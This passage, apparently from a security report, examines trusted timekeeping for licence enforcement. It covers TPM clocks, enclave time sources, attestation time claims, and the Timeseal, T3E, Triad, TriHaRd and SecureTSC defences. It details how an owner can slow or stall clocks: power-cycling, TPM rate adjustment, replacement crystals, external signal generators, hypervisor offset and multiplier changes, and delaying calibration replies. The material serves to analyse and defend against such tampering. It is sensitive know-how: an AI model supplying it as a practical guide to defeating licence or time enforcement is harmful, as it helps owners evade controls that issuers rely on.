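The signature can also cover data from the requester, such as a nonce. Other signed TPM statements, including those that describe which software the machine has started, also contain Clock, both counts and the safe flag.

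Because Time and Clock advance together, the difference between them stays the same until the next restart. If it grows while both counts stay the same, somebody has moved Clock forward. The Trusted Computing Group considers this difference a privacy risk, because it is distinctive enough to help identify a machine. The counts could also help identify a machine, so for many keys the TPM adds a secret constant to them before signing. A verifier can still see that a count has changed, but not its actual value.

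### How an owner can stop or slow it

The consortium's security analysis assumes that nobody physically attacks the TPM, but it describes a way to keep Clock from advancing past a certain point by repeatedly cutting the power. Suppose a TPM saves Clock every 70 minutes and the last saved value is 1,000 hours. If the owner runs the machine for an hour, cuts the power without a proper shutdown and starts it again, Clock goes back to 1,000 hours. After 24 such sessions, the machine has run for a day, but Clock has never gone past 1,001 hours.

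A verifier that looks only at Clock would miss this attack, but signed reports would reveal it, since the safe flag would be off in all of them and the reset count would have gone up by 24. The specification suggests restricting a key with a rule that uses the reset count as well as Time, such as a limit of 20 minutes or two reboots.

Slowing the clock takes less effort. The consortium requires a TPM's normal rate to be within 15% (150,000 ppm) of real time, which is 3,000 times the tolerance to which computer crystals are usually cut. Software can adjust the rate by up to 15% either way to correct for such an inaccurate oscillator. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* describes fine, medium and coarse steps, which change the rate of both Time and Clock.

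In one of the specification's examples, a TPM has a 10 MHz oscillator and adds a second to Clock after a set number of cycles. Software can set that number anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5 million. If the oscillator runs at 10 MHz and the owner chooses 11.5 million, each counted second takes 1.15 true seconds, so the clock runs 13% slow and falls about 48 days behind in a year. If the oscillator runs at 8.5 MHz, the slowest rate allowed, the same setting makes the clock 26% slow.

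The specification gives a worst-case error of 32.5% fast or slow (roughly 1.15 × 1.15) when a bad oscillator and a hostile adjustment combine. The permitted adjustment alone is 15%. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) cites the 32.5% figure as a weakness of systems that use a TPM as the time source for an enclave.

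The consortium plays down the danger by noting that anyone with the password to adjust the rate could also set Clock far into the future. That is little comfort to someone enforcing a licence, because the owner of a licensed chip wants a slow clock and would never set it forward. The signed time report also omits the rate adjustment, so a verifier has to work out the rate from several reports.

The Trusted Computing Group's draft *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025) allows a TPM to be implemented in hardware, firmware or software. The TPM library specification lets a TPM take its time from the environment in which it runs, so a software TPM's signed time can be only as reliable as the computer that runs it.

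### Battery-backed clocks

A TPM doesn't normally measure the time a machine spends switched off. In a PC, the battery-backed real-time clock does that. It halves the 32,768 Hz signal from its crystal fifteen times to get one pulse a second, and counts the pulses to keep the date. A coin cell keeps it running for years without other power. Even with a skew of 20 ppm, it would be only about ten and a half minutes out after the PC had been switched off for a year.

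Anyone in charge of a PC can change its real-time clock. Software with administrator rights can write a new date. The owner can also take out the battery, after which the clock usually restarts from a default date or holds a meaningless one. An old battery can fail with the same result, without any tampering. Many of these clocks have a flag that shows when the oscillator has stopped, but ordinary software can usually clear it. The Trusted Computing Group lists the PC's real-time clock among the things an adversary may manipulate.

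The TPM prevents the owner from moving Clock back, even if the owner sets the real-time clock back by a month. But if the machine has been switched off for a month, the owner can leave Clock a month behind by never moving it forward. Without an outside time source, neither clock can show how long the machine was off.

### Tying a device's ticks to outside time

A verifier can measure a TPM's rate if it can link the TPM's readings to an outside clock at two separate moments. Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, an IETF draft that expired in January 2023, describe a suitable link. Their method, TUDA, is for devices that cannot always answer a verifier's request, for example because a network filter lets data through in only one direction. The device instead gets a signed timestamp from a time authority in three steps:

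1. The TPM signs its current tick count. Call this reading L, for "left".
2. The device sends a hash of that signed reading to the authority, which signs it together with the time, U.
3. The TPM signs a second tick count, R, together with a hash of the authority's reply.

The hashes prove that the authority signed after the TPM produced L and before the TPM signed R, as in a Roughtime chain. If the authority is honest, the TPM's count at time U was therefore between L and R. This is true however fast or slowly the TPM's clock runs.

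Fuchs and colleagues use the result to date later reports. With all the values in seconds, a report signed when the count is E dates from between

U + (E − R) and U + (E − L)

Suppose L is 1,000.0, R is 1,000.4 and U is 12:00:00. A report signed at a count of 4,600.0 was then made between 12:59:59.6 and 13:00:00. This calculation assumes the clock has kept the right rate since noon, so the draft treats clock error as a reason to get a fresh timestamp.

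If the verifier keeps the old timestamp as well, it can calculate the skew. One exchange shows only the offset, but two exchanges without a restart in between give

(L₂ − R₁) ÷ (U₂ − U₁) − 1 ≤ skew ≤ (R₂ − L₁) ÷ (U₂ − U₁) − 1

For example, suppose the verifier has these values:

| | L | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 1,000.0 s | Monday 12:00:00 | 1,000.2 s |
| Second exchange | 87,404.2 s | Tuesday 12:00:00 | 87,404.4 s |

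The TPM counted between 86,404.0 and 86,404.4 seconds in a true day of 86,400. Its skew was between +46 and +51 ppm.

In practice the gaps between L and R may be longer, because TPMs are slow. Fuchs and colleagues recommend at most one attestation every ten seconds, which they say leaves about 80% of the TPM's capacity free. That implies each attestation takes about two seconds. With two-second gaps, exchanges a day apart give a range 46 ppm wide, and exchanges a month apart give a range about 1.5 ppm wide. Timestamps in whole seconds would widen both ranges. In the TPM 2.0 version of the method, each reading includes the reset and restart counts, so the verifier can check that the TPM ran without interruption.

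If the owner holds back the authority's reply, the range only gets wider, as with Roughtime. To make a clock that runs 13% slow look as if it might be correct over a day, the owner would need a gap of about three hours between L and R, and a verifier can reject any gap longer than a few seconds. However, the result is only an average, so a clock that ran slow in the morning and equally fast in the afternoon would appear to have no skew.

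### Time fields in attestation reports

Few report formats guarantee that a verifier gets the readings it would need. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, defines a general format for attestation reports made up of fields called claims. One optional claim is a timestamp, in whole seconds, for when the device created the report. Other data in the report, such as the device's last satellite position, may be older, sometimes by days. The timestamp doesn't replace a freshness check such as a nonce.

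Three other claims describe how long the device has been running:

- Uptime is the number of seconds since the device started.
- Boot count is the number of times it has started.
- Boot seed is a value that distinguishes one start from another.

Uptime is precise enough for measuring skew, even though it is reported in whole seconds. Rounding can change the difference between two readings by up to one second, which is 12 ppm over a day and 0.4 ppm over 30 days. The boot seed shows whether the device restarted between readings. But the uptime has to come from a hardware counter that the owner's software cannot change, and the uptime claim alone doesn't prove that it did.

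The *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* adapts the format for data-centre equipment, including accelerators. It comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs. The profile requires a nonce, while uptime, boot count and boot seed are optional. It describes its optional claims as "typically non-verifiable" and meant for information, and it lists no timestamp for the report's creation. However, each manufacturer can add up to five claims of its own, preferably no longer than 100 bytes each, which is ample space for a counter reading.

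NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes what a verifier can learn about the company's AI chips, including the driver and firmware versions, whether the software measurements match the expected values, and whether the nonce matches. None of these is a reading of the GPU's clock. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the attestation process for Hopper chips, which uses the usual nonce and signed report and does not involve the GPU's clock.

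The result that a checking service issues after examining a device's report can also include a timestamp, but this gives the service's time and no information about the chip's clock. To measure an accelerator's skew, a verifier would need the manufacturer to add a signed counter reading or at least a trustworthy uptime.

### Physical interference with an oscillator

A signed counter reading is still only a count of pulses, and the owner may be able to change how fast the pulses arrive. The simplest way is to heat or cool the device, but temperature has little effect on quartz. Compared with one at 25 °C, a real-time clock with a tuning-fork crystal would lose about 66 minutes over a year at 85 °C and about 78 minutes at −40 °C. For the crystal that drives a processor's counter, Najafi and Wei's estimate for an overheated server comes to only about ten minutes a year.

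Heat matters more if the chip keeps time with an on-die RC oscillator, which can be off by up to 5% and so could fall 18 days behind in a year.

Light can also change a crystal's frequency. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an insider who shines a laser at the quartz crystal in an industrial control unit. The crystal's frequency changes substantially, so the unit's clock runs at the wrong rate and the machinery becomes unstable. The attack leaves no digital traces. The owner of a licensed chip has easier options, but a laser or heater could be useful if inspectors sometimes open the machine, because the owner can remove the equipment beforehand.

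A replacement crystal can produce a much larger change. Replacing a 48 MHz crystal with a 44.16 MHz one would slow everything that depends on it by 8%, assuming the machine still ran. Parts that exchange data with other equipment might fail because they would send it at the wrong speed.

The owner might not gain any computing power from this. If the processor takes its speed from the same crystal, it also runs 8% slower. A licence for 365 counted days would last about 397 true days, but the processor would complete the same number of cycles. To benefit, the owner would also have to raise the multiplier that sets the processor's speed, and a chipmaker could lock that setting.

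The most flexible method is to disconnect the crystal and feed in a signal from a generator, which lets the owner change the rate from moment to moment. An owner who had learned how the original crystal responds to temperature could imitate it while a verifier was measuring, then slow the signal down afterwards. They could also try stopping the signal, so that the counter pauses without recording a restart. The Trusted Computing Group requires a TPM to reliably indicate if Time has stopped advancing, but its rules don't cover the counters in other chips.

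| Interference | Effect on the clock | Possible loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a tuning-fork crystal from 25 to 85 °C | About 126 ppm slower | 66 minutes |
| Cooling it from 25 to −40 °C | About 148 ppm slower | 78 minutes |
| Heating a server from 60 to 80 °C | Skew changes by about 20 ppm | 10 minutes |
| Shining a laser on quartz | Frequency changes while the light is on | Depends on the laser and crystal |
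| Fitting an 8% slower crystal | 80,000 ppm slower | 29 days |
| Feeding in an external signal | Any rate at which the chip still works | Up to the owner, within that limit |

### Comparing clocks on the chip

A chip can detect some of this interference by comparing two of its own clocks. The clock manager in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, counts the cycles of a fast clock during one cycle of a slow clock that is always on, and raises an error if the count is outside limits set by the chip's firmware. It can also detect that a clock has stopped.

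With a fast clock of 100 MHz and a slow one of 200 kHz, the count should be 500 fast cycles per slow cycle. If somebody slows only the fast clock by 8%, the count falls to 460 and the chip can raise an alarm. But one count in 500 is 2,000 ppm, so a comparison this short cannot detect the small changes caused by heating a crystal. A longer count would give finer resolution, but the accuracy of the slow clock would still limit the check. If the slow clock comes from an RC oscillator that may be off by 2%, the alarm limits have to be at least that wide. Measuring each chip's normal ratio at the factory would make tighter limits possible, though they would still have to allow for temperature changes.

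A bigger problem is that the chip sees only the ratio between the two clocks. If the fast clock's frequency changes by a fraction a and the slow clock's by a fraction b, then

new count = old count × (1 + a) ÷ (1 + b)

For small changes, the count shifts by approximately a − b. If the two changes are equal, the count stays the same. For example, when both clocks slow by 8%, the fast one runs at 92 MHz and the slow one at 184 kHz, and the count is still exactly 500.

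Comparing two clocks inside a device cannot reveal a slower replacement crystal if both clocks run from that crystal, because both slow by the same proportion. Two silicon oscillators on one chip are only partly independent, since heat and supply voltage tend to push them in the same direction. Comparing a quartz crystal with a ring oscillator is better because they respond very differently to heat and voltage. An owner who fitted a slower crystal would have to slow the ring oscillator to match, perhaps by lowering the supply voltage. That is harder, especially if the chip also monitors its voltage and temperature, but an owner with spare chips to practise on might manage it.

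Some proposed licensing designs would have the chip compare clocks in this way, but detecting a change that affects all the clocks equally requires a time reference that the owner cannot reach. If every clock in a device ran 8% slow, the ratios between them would stay normal, but two TUDA exchanges a day apart would show that the device had lost almost two hours.

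## Attacks on the time an enclave sees, and defences

A TPM has its own clock, whose speed a verifier can at least measure, but an enclave has to read the time from an outside source. Most of this research uses Intel SGX, which cannot place a hardware timer's registers in an enclave's protected memory and lets the operating system control when the enclave runs.

A licence check in an enclave could run exactly as programmed and still give the wrong answer if the operating system supplied last year's date. In *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*, Anwar and Srivastava sort the possible attacks into three kinds. A scheduling attack suspends the threads that keep time. A delay attack delays a time message inside the machine, on its way to the enclave. A network attack interferes with messages from outside servers, and it works on an enclave much as it does on any other client.

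### Intel's trusted time function

Early versions of SGX offered enclaves a protected clock through the function sgx_get_trusted_time. The clock had a battery and belonged to Intel's Management Engine, a small processor separate from the main one. The operating system could neither read nor set it. An enclave supplied by Intel read the clock and sent the count, in whole seconds, to the application's enclave over an encrypted session. The count started from a random date, so the function could measure intervals but could not give the date by itself.

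The encrypted messages still passed through the operating system. Anwar and Srivastava, who later worked on a defence called Timeseal, delayed each message by a random time of up to one second. When the enclave measured one second, the true interval was anywhere from almost nothing to 2.5 seconds. When it measured four seconds, the true interval was between 2.2 and 5.5 seconds.

These errors come from the difference between the delays at the start and end of an interval. If every message were exactly one second late, the enclave would still measure intervals correctly. The owner of a licensed chip would more likely hold a single message for a long time. Suppose the enclave requests the time on 1 June and the owner delivers the answer on 1 July. The answer is genuine and in the right order, and the enclave has no other clock to show that it is a month old. The enclave could then keep working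 for a month after its licence expired. The owner would have to leave it idle through June, so the attack moves the permitted running time later without adding to it.

Intel removed the function from its Linux development kit in 2020. In *T3E*, Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023) found no official explanation. They mention discussions about the licensing of the Linux driver, and suggest that Intel's move of SGX to servers may also have played a part, because servers don't use the Management Engine. Intel offered no replacement, so enclaves had to get the time mainly from the processor's own counter or from devices or servers elsewhere.

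### Interrupting an enclave and changing its counter

On first-generation SGX hardware, an enclave could not read the timestamp counter (TSC) and had to get its value from untrusted software. The second generation lets an enclave read the counter directly. While the enclave runs uninterrupted, nothing outside it can change the reading unless the hypervisor has set the processor to intercept every read.

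The operating system can break in whenever it likes. The processor then saves the enclave's state in protected memory and hands the core to the operating system, which can leave the enclave suspended for a millisecond or a month. During that time the operating system can also shift the counter's reading through the offset register. A hypervisor can set both an offset and a multiplier for each virtual machine:

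reading = multiplier × hardware count + offset

Hypervisors need these settings for legitimate reasons, such as keeping a virtual machine's time continuous when they move it to different hardware. But they also give the owner a simple way to hide a pause. Take a counter that runs at 2,900 MHz. In an hour it counts

2,900,000,000 × 3,600 = 10.44 trillion cycles

If the hypervisor suspends the enclave for an hour and lowers the offset by 10.44 trillion ticks, the enclave resumes with the reading it had before, and its clock is an hour behind. The hypervisor can also slow the clock steadily by lowering the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.92, the enclave's clock runs 8% slow, as it would with an 8% slower crystal. However, the owner doesn't have to open the machine, and the rest of the machine runs at full speed.

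Normally, interrupted code simply continues with its next instruction, so an enclave has no direct sign of the interruption. Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023), in *AEX-Notify*, designed an extension to SGX that gives it one. AEX stands for "asynchronous enclave exit", Intel's term for an interruption of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The enclave sets a bit in its protected memory to ask for notifications.
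2. When an interruption occurs, the processor saves the enclave's state as usual.
3. When the operating system resumes the enclave, the processor starts a handler that the enclave's developer wrote, instead of going straight back to the interrupted code.
4. The handler does its checks, and a new instruction lets it return to the interrupted code without leaving the enclave.

Constable and colleagues built AEX-Notify to stop attackers from extracting an enclave's secrets by running it one instruction at a time. Intel adopted it, and a remote verifier can check that an enclave has it switched on. An enclave can use it to detect an interruption but not to measure how long it lasted, because the handler runs after the enclave resumes and the notification doesn't include the duration. If the counter has advanced by 50 microseconds, the interruption could have lasted 50 microseconds or a week.

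### Timeseal and counting threads

*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) describes a defence from before the notifications existed. Timeseal uses Intel's trusted time function for whole seconds and measures fractions of a second by having threads inside the enclave count as fast as they can. One thread keeps requesting the trusted time. The others add to their own counters, and the enclave calculates

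time = whole seconds + counts so far ÷ average counts per second

This improves the resolution from one second to about 0.1 milliseconds. It also helps expose a delay attack. If the operating system holds one message for 0.4 seconds and lets the next through immediately, the threads count 1.4 seconds between two ticks and then 0.6 seconds before the next. The enclave can infer where the true ticks were and gradually correct its clock.

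To hide the delay, an attacker would have to suspend the counting threads at the right moments. Timeseal makes this harder by using several threads that take turns counting, and it randomly changes their order and the length of their turns every second. An attacker may therefore suspend a thread that isn't counting at that moment.

Under attack, the clock is less accurate than its finer resolution suggests. When the attacker delayed messages by a second, Timeseal's average error was about 140 milliseconds, and one reading in twenty was off by roughly 350 milliseconds or more. That is still a large improvement on an undefended enclave. But an attacker who suspends all the threads at once can stop the count. The design treats this as a denial of service, which an attacker trying to stay hidden would avoid. A constant delay would also leave no uneven ticks to detect.

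Timeseal also has a more practical problem, because it depends on the function that Intel removed a year later. Later designs still check a clock against a count of instructions, but in a different way.

### T3E and limited reuse of timestamps

Hamidy and colleagues' T3E (TPM-based Trusted Time Extensions) replaces Intel's clock with a TPM. It sets its starting date from an outside time authority, then repeatedly requests signed timestamps from the TPM and moves its own clock forward only when one arrives. As with network time, signatures and nonces prevent forgery and replay but not delay.

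The designers' answer is to limit how often the enclave may use each timestamp. They calculate the limit as

maximum uses = average time between timestamps ÷ average time per use

Suppose a TPM delivers a timestamp every 280 milliseconds and the application needs the time for an operation that takes 4 milliseconds. Each timestamp can then be used 70 times. If the owner holds back the next timestamp, the enclave completes its 70 operations and stops until a new one arrives. The owner can still delay the clock, but the application slows down or stops, and its users may notice.

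This works well for an application that needs the time constantly, but badly for one that seldom needs it. If the application in the example asks for the time only once a minute, the owner can make a single timestamp last for all 70 uses, or 70 minutes, without triggering anything. Hamidy and colleagues accept that T3E may not be ideal for low usage, and propose adjusting the limit to the load as future work. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, who designed a rival system called Triad, object that T3E relies on the client giving up on slow answers. If the client waits indefinitely, the error has no upper limit.

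The limit is also hard to set because the right number depends on the code, the workload and the hardware. In the designers' tests, the average time to get a timestamp ranged from 30 to 402 milliseconds, depending on the machine and the type of signature. They say T3E has lower latency than Intel's old function, but that is hard to reconcile with Anwar and Srivastava's measurements, in which a TPM took about 32 milliseconds and Intel's function only a few. T3E does have finer granularity, because a TPM counts milliseconds and Intel's function counted seconds. But it also has the TPM's other weaknesses, including a clock rate that the owner can adjust.

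Limiting how many times the enclave can use each timestamp is useful for a licensed chip because it caps the work done per timestamp, however long the owner delays the next one. To get more work out of the chip, the owner has to let the clock advance.

### Triad and a shared timeline

An enclave cannot measure how long it was suspended, but another enclave that kept running can. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes a group of three enclaves on different machines in the same local network. Each has a thread that reads the TSC many times per millisecond and stores the latest time. After an interruption, the enclave marks its stored time as "tainted", stops answering clients and requests the time from the other two. If both are also tainted, it queries an outside time authority.

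The enclave then compares the answer with the last timestamp it stored before the interruption. It adopts a later answer, but if the answer is earlier, it keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible step so that its clock never runs backwards.

A separate check is meant to catch changes in the counter's rate. The enclave counts how many additions the processor completes in 2 milliseconds of TSC time, and shuts down if the result differs by more than 5% from the figure it recorded at the start. A clock running 4% slow would pass this check but lose about two weeks in a year. The measurement is much more precise than the limit. In the original tests, the results fell within a range of 20 in nearly 54,000. In later tests by other researchers, the standard deviation was about 5 parts per million after removing two outliers. But the check cannot detect a change that affects the processor's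 speed and the TSC equally, as a slower crystal on the board would.

Three clocks in a sample run had average errors of less than half a millisecond, although one clock's error briefly reached 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues had changed the Linux settings to reduce interruptions, so 1,000 of them took about ten minutes to accumulate instead of four seconds. They didn't test the system under attack.

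### How one bad node misleads the others

Bettinger and colleagues tested Triad in their 2025 analysis. They could not get the original program, so they wrote their own from the published description, which leaves some details of the calibration unspecified. Their results therefore apply directly to their version, but the main weaknesses are in the published design.

Calibration is one weakness. To convert counter cycles into seconds, an enclave asks the time authority to wait for a stated time before replying, and counts the cycles in the meantime. The exchange has to fit between two interruptions, because the owner could change the counter during an interruption. On the original hardware the longest uninterrupted period was about 1.6 seconds, so a modest network delay makes a big difference to the measurement.

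In the tests, the true frequency was 2,900 MHz and the enclave compared replies that came immediately with replies that came after one second. The attacker couldn't read the encrypted requests but could tell the two types of reply apart by their timing. Delaying only the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds made the enclave count 1.1 seconds' worth of cycles for what it took to be one second:

2,900 × 1.1 = 3,190 MHz

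The enclave then divided its count by a number that was too large, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying only the immediate replies made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

The other weakness is that an enclave adopts any later time it receives, so all nodes follow the fastest clock. When Bettinger and colleagues sped up one of three nodes, the two honest nodes kept fairly good time as long as they were not interrupted. After 104 seconds, the researchers began interrupting the honest nodes at the rate seen in the original Triad experiments. Both honest nodes requested the time, received the fast node's answer and jumped forward, by about 35 milliseconds at first, and they kept jumping forward after further interruptions. The error can grow without limit because an honest node that has picked up the false time can pass it on to others, and the group contacts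 the time authority only when all its members are tainted at once.

The same thing happens without an attacker, but more slowly. In one eight-hour test, ordinary calibration errors left one clock with a skew of 210 ppm, and the others sometimes jumped ahead by 50 to 70 milliseconds to match it.

An attacker who controls the operating system can leave a slow Triad clock uncorrected by preventing most interruptions to the enclave. Triad was designed for an operating system that adds interruptions, and the enclave compares its time with an outside source only after one occurs. On the test machine, with the timekeeping thread on its own core, most interruptions were 5.4 minutes apart. A clock that loses 91 milliseconds a second falls almost half a minute behind in that time, and the enclave keeps serving the wrong time without any loss of availability.

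A licence holder would want a slow clock. A fast clock is more useful to someone who wants to harm others in the group, for example by making their licences appear to expire early.

### TriHaRd

Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026) then designed a replacement, *TriHaRd*. It keeps the cluster of enclaves and the monitoring thread, but only the time authority can correct an enclave's clock, while the other enclaves can only confirm or reject it.

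**Calibration.** An enclave first uses messages from the time authority to measure its counter's frequency over a long period, such as 100 seconds. A longer measurement reduces the error caused by a delayed reply. A 100-millisecond delay distorts a one-second measurement by 10% but a 100-second measurement by only 0.1%. After this calibration, the enclave contacts the authority about once a minute with an exchange based on NTP and makes small corrections to its clock.

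At each stage the enclave compares its offset from the authority with a tolerance. The designers allow a skew of 15 ppm, the same allowance as in NTP, over the 64 seconds between requests:

0.000015 × 64 s = 0.00096 s = 960 microseconds

An enclave cannot serve timestamps if its clock is off by more than about 1 millisecond. A clock with a skew of 14 ppm would be off by 896 microseconds after 64 seconds, just within this limit. A clock running 8% slow would reach the limit in about 12 milliseconds.

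**Interruptions and self-tainting.** As in Triad, a thread repeatedly reads the counter and compares it with a count of simple instructions. The thread runs at a fixed speed on a core that the operating system reserves for it, so that honest machines rarely interrupt it. If the thread is interrupted, AEX-Notify notifies the enclave, which then marks its time as tainted.

TriHaRd also taints the time if no interruption has occurred for a certain period (1.5 seconds in the tests), so an operating system can no longer avoid the checks by leaving the enclave undisturbed. The enclave measures this period with the counter it is checking, but a counter running 8% slow would lengthen it only to 1.63 seconds, which makes little difference.

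**The limit on counter jumps.** After each interruption, the handler compares the counter with the last stored value. The counter must not have gone backwards, or forward by more than a set amount, which the designers call the panic threshold. In the tests this was 100 microseconds.

A limit on forward jumps helps defend against an attacker who lets the clock run slow, serves the wrong time, and pushes the counter forward to the right value just before each check. The limit restricts how much lost time the attacker can make up in one jump. If a jump exceeds the limit, the enclave can shut down or report the event to the other nodes.

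The limit cannot detect a long pause if the attacker resets the counter to just above its old value, because the enclave would see only a small, acceptable advance. The enclave would still be tainted, however, and would have to pass the next check before serving the time again.

**Peer checks.** An enclave clears the taint by exchanging messages with the others to compare clocks. Each reply also includes the sender's judgement of whether the requester's clock is correct, and both sides must agree. Otherwise, an attacker could delay the replies to a slow enclave until its clock seemed to match. A sequence number prevents the attacker from reusing old replies. The enclave also discards any reply if an interruption occurred during the exchange, so the attacker cannot adjust the counter between the request and the reply.

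The number of confirmations an enclave needs depends on how many machines the attacker might control. If that number is at most f, the cluster needs

N = 2f + 1

machines, and each enclave needs f confirmations. An honest enclave has 2f other enclaves around it, of which at most f are on bad machines, so it can get all its confirmations from honest ones. An enclave on a bad machine has at most f − 1 allies, so at least one confirmation has to come from an honest machine. With three machines, the cluster tolerates one bad one and each enclave needs one confirmation. With five, it tolerates two and needs two.

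Many systems of this kind need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, because a faulty machine can send conflicting messages to the others. TriHaRd can work with fewer because SGX protects the program in each enclave. A malicious owner can delay messages and distort the counter, but cannot rewrite the program or forge its messages.

**Serving the time.** An application gets a timestamp only if the enclave has passed its latest checks with the authority and its peers, and no interruption or self-tainting has occurred since. Before returning the timestamp, the enclave also waits for the monitoring thread to store a new value. If the operating system has suspended that thread, the application waits instead of receiving an old time. The application can use AEX-Notify in its own code to make sure that no interruption occurs between receiving the timestamp and using it.

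### Measured results

Bettinger and colleagues ran both systems on one 32-core server and on a group of virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each cluster had three nodes, and in the attacks one of them was malicious.

| | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| One server, no attack | Skew of hundreds of ppm or more | Within 50 microseconds; skew at most about 0.3 ppm |
| Several machines, no attack | Errors from tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
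| Availability on one server, no attack | 99.8–99.9% | 99.98–99.995% |
| Largest frequency error without detection (slow clock) | 291 MHz | 0.2 MHz |
| Error of the attacked clock | Lost 93 milliseconds per second | Stayed within 130 microseconds |

The 0.2 MHz figure follows fairly directly from the settings. An attacker has to bring a slow clock back to the right time at each check, about every 1.5 seconds, with a jump of no more than 100 microseconds. The most the clock can lose is therefore about

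100 microseconds ÷ 1.5 seconds = 67 ppm

On a 2,900 MHz counter, 0.2 MHz is 69 ppm. The error also doesn't accumulate, because the jumps that hide the slow rate restore the time the clock lost. An attacker can run the clock slower by making several smaller jumps before each check, but every jump interrupts the enclave. Even with single jumps, the attacked enclave was available only 60% of the time, and some requests took up to a second. Whenever the attacker made the clock run faster than the tolerance allowed, the enclave ended up unavailable.

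The evidence is weaker for the cluster of separate machines. The Azure machines lacked a processor instruction that AEX-Notify needs, so the researchers imitated it in software and could not test direct attacks on the counter there. They ran those attacks only on the single server, by writing the malicious changes into the enclave's code. They also didn't test changes to the counter's own rate, and relied instead on the instruction count and the earlier experiments on it.

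A bigger difficulty for licensing is the assumption that most machines are honest. The enclaves must be close together for their clocks to agree within a fraction of a millisecond, so they would normally be in the same data centre. If one company owns all the machines there and wants to extend its licences, every machine is dishonest (f = N). The company could slow every node by the same amount, and they would all confirm each other's time.

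The check with the time authority would then be the main protection. It can still work well if the enclave rejects slow replies. A clock running 8% slow loses about five seconds between requests, and the owner would need to add more than ten seconds to the round trip to hide this by delaying the reply. The required delay grows with every request. For a dated licence, a simple enclave that regularly contacts an authenticated server and stops working without an answer would provide much of the benefit. The peer checks become valuable when a wrong time does harm within milliseconds, or when different parties own the machines.

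Calibration against the authority also limits the damage from a slower replacement crystal. If somebody fitted one before the enclave started, the enclave would measure a lower frequency and still keep correct time. The measured frequency would be worth reporting to a verifier, since a counter that runs at 2,668 MHz when it should run at 2,900 MHz needs an explanation.

### Protected counters for whole virtual machines

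Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor that runs it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Both include a protected version of the TSC, which removes much of the need for clusters and counting threads.

*Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) describes AMD's SecureTSC feature. The processor starts from the number of cycles since the last reset and ignores any later writes to the counter register. It multiplies this number by a scale and adds an offset, as it does for an ordinary virtual machine, but with SecureTSC both values are in memory belonging to the protected machine. The hypervisor chooses a frequency when it launches the machine, and AMD's separate security processor calculates the scale from it. The protected machine can request the values from the security processor.

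Juffinger, Neela and Gruss, in *Not So Secure TSC*, tested this on an AMD server. Over 2.5 seconds they lowered the hypervisor's own counter in steps from 10.1 trillion to 2.0 trillion. The protected machine's counter was unaffected and stayed at about 6.7 trillion. They also found that the hypervisor could not change the frequency after launch. An owner could still suspend the virtual machine, but its counter would keep running, so the elapsed time would be detectable when the machine resumed.

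Intel TDX provides a similar guarantee in a different way. According to Bettinger and colleagues, software inside the protected machine cannot write to the counter's registers. If the hypervisor shifts the counter while the machine is not running, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the machine.

Juffinger and colleagues found a problem with SecureTSC that concerns privacy more than accuracy. The offset was zero in all their experiments, so a protected machine could work out exactly how long the physical server had been running. Since servers seldom start at the same moment, two virtual machines that calculate the same running time are probably on the same server. An attacker could use this to find a target for attacks that need shared hardware. With a threshold of 0.13 seconds, their method identified every pair in a test of 16 virtual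 machines on one server. They estimate that renting 480 virtual machines in a data centre with 50,000 suitable servers would give a 90% chance that two of them share a server, and would cost about $50 on Amazon's cloud.

AMD acknowledged the finding and considered it outside the threats SecureTSC is meant to address. The researchers recommend hiding the offset from the protected machine. That would protect customers' privacy but also remove information about the physical server that a verifier might want.

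The 0.13-second limit on precision arises because different cores start their counters at slightly different times. The researchers saw differences of up to 2²⁸ cycles, which is 0.13 seconds at 2 GHz. A program's time could shift by that much when it moves from one core to another. This would be serious for a trading system but irrelevant to a licence that lasts for months.

SecureTSC and TDX protect the counter from software, but not from a replacement crystal. Neither provides the date, so the virtual machine still has to get it from an authenticated server. The virtual machine can use the counter, which the hypervisor cannot slow, to measure the round trip and the time since the server's last answer.

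These systems also put much more software inside the protected boundary. An SGX enclave can be a small program that outsiders can inspect, while a protected virtual machine includes an entire operating system. Cloud customers use such machines to protect their data from the cloud company, but in a licensing scheme the chip's owner may be the customer, the cloud company or both. If the owner chooses the software in the virtual machine, that software can misreport an accurate counter. The verifier would have to require a particular approved operating system and check it through attestation.

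A purpose-built chip could place its timer under a smaller trusted layer. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a toolkit for small devices built on RISC-V, an open processor design. The main timer on these devices is a register that only software at the processor's highest privilege level can write. The operating system runs at a lower level, so it cannot change the timer, and enclaves can read a copy of it directly. The trusted program that manages the enclaves also counts the time each one has spent running, so an enclave can compare that with the total time that has passed.

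Any firmware running at the highest privilege level can set the timer to an arbitrary value. If the owner can install such firmware, the arrangement is no safer than the offset register on an Intel processor. If the manufacturer must sign all such firmware, software alone cannot falsify the timer, and the owner can tamper only with the board's oscillator and the network cable.

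## Clocks and usage meters that enforce licences

Whichever protected clock a device has, a time-limited licence uses it in the same way. The licence is a small file that names a device and an expiry date, and the issuer signs it so that the owner cannot change either. The device checks the signature, reads its clock and runs only if

clock reading < expiry date

The signature protects the expiry date but not the clock reading, so an owner who wants more time can tamper with the clock. This is easiest when the device is offline and nothing corrects the clock.

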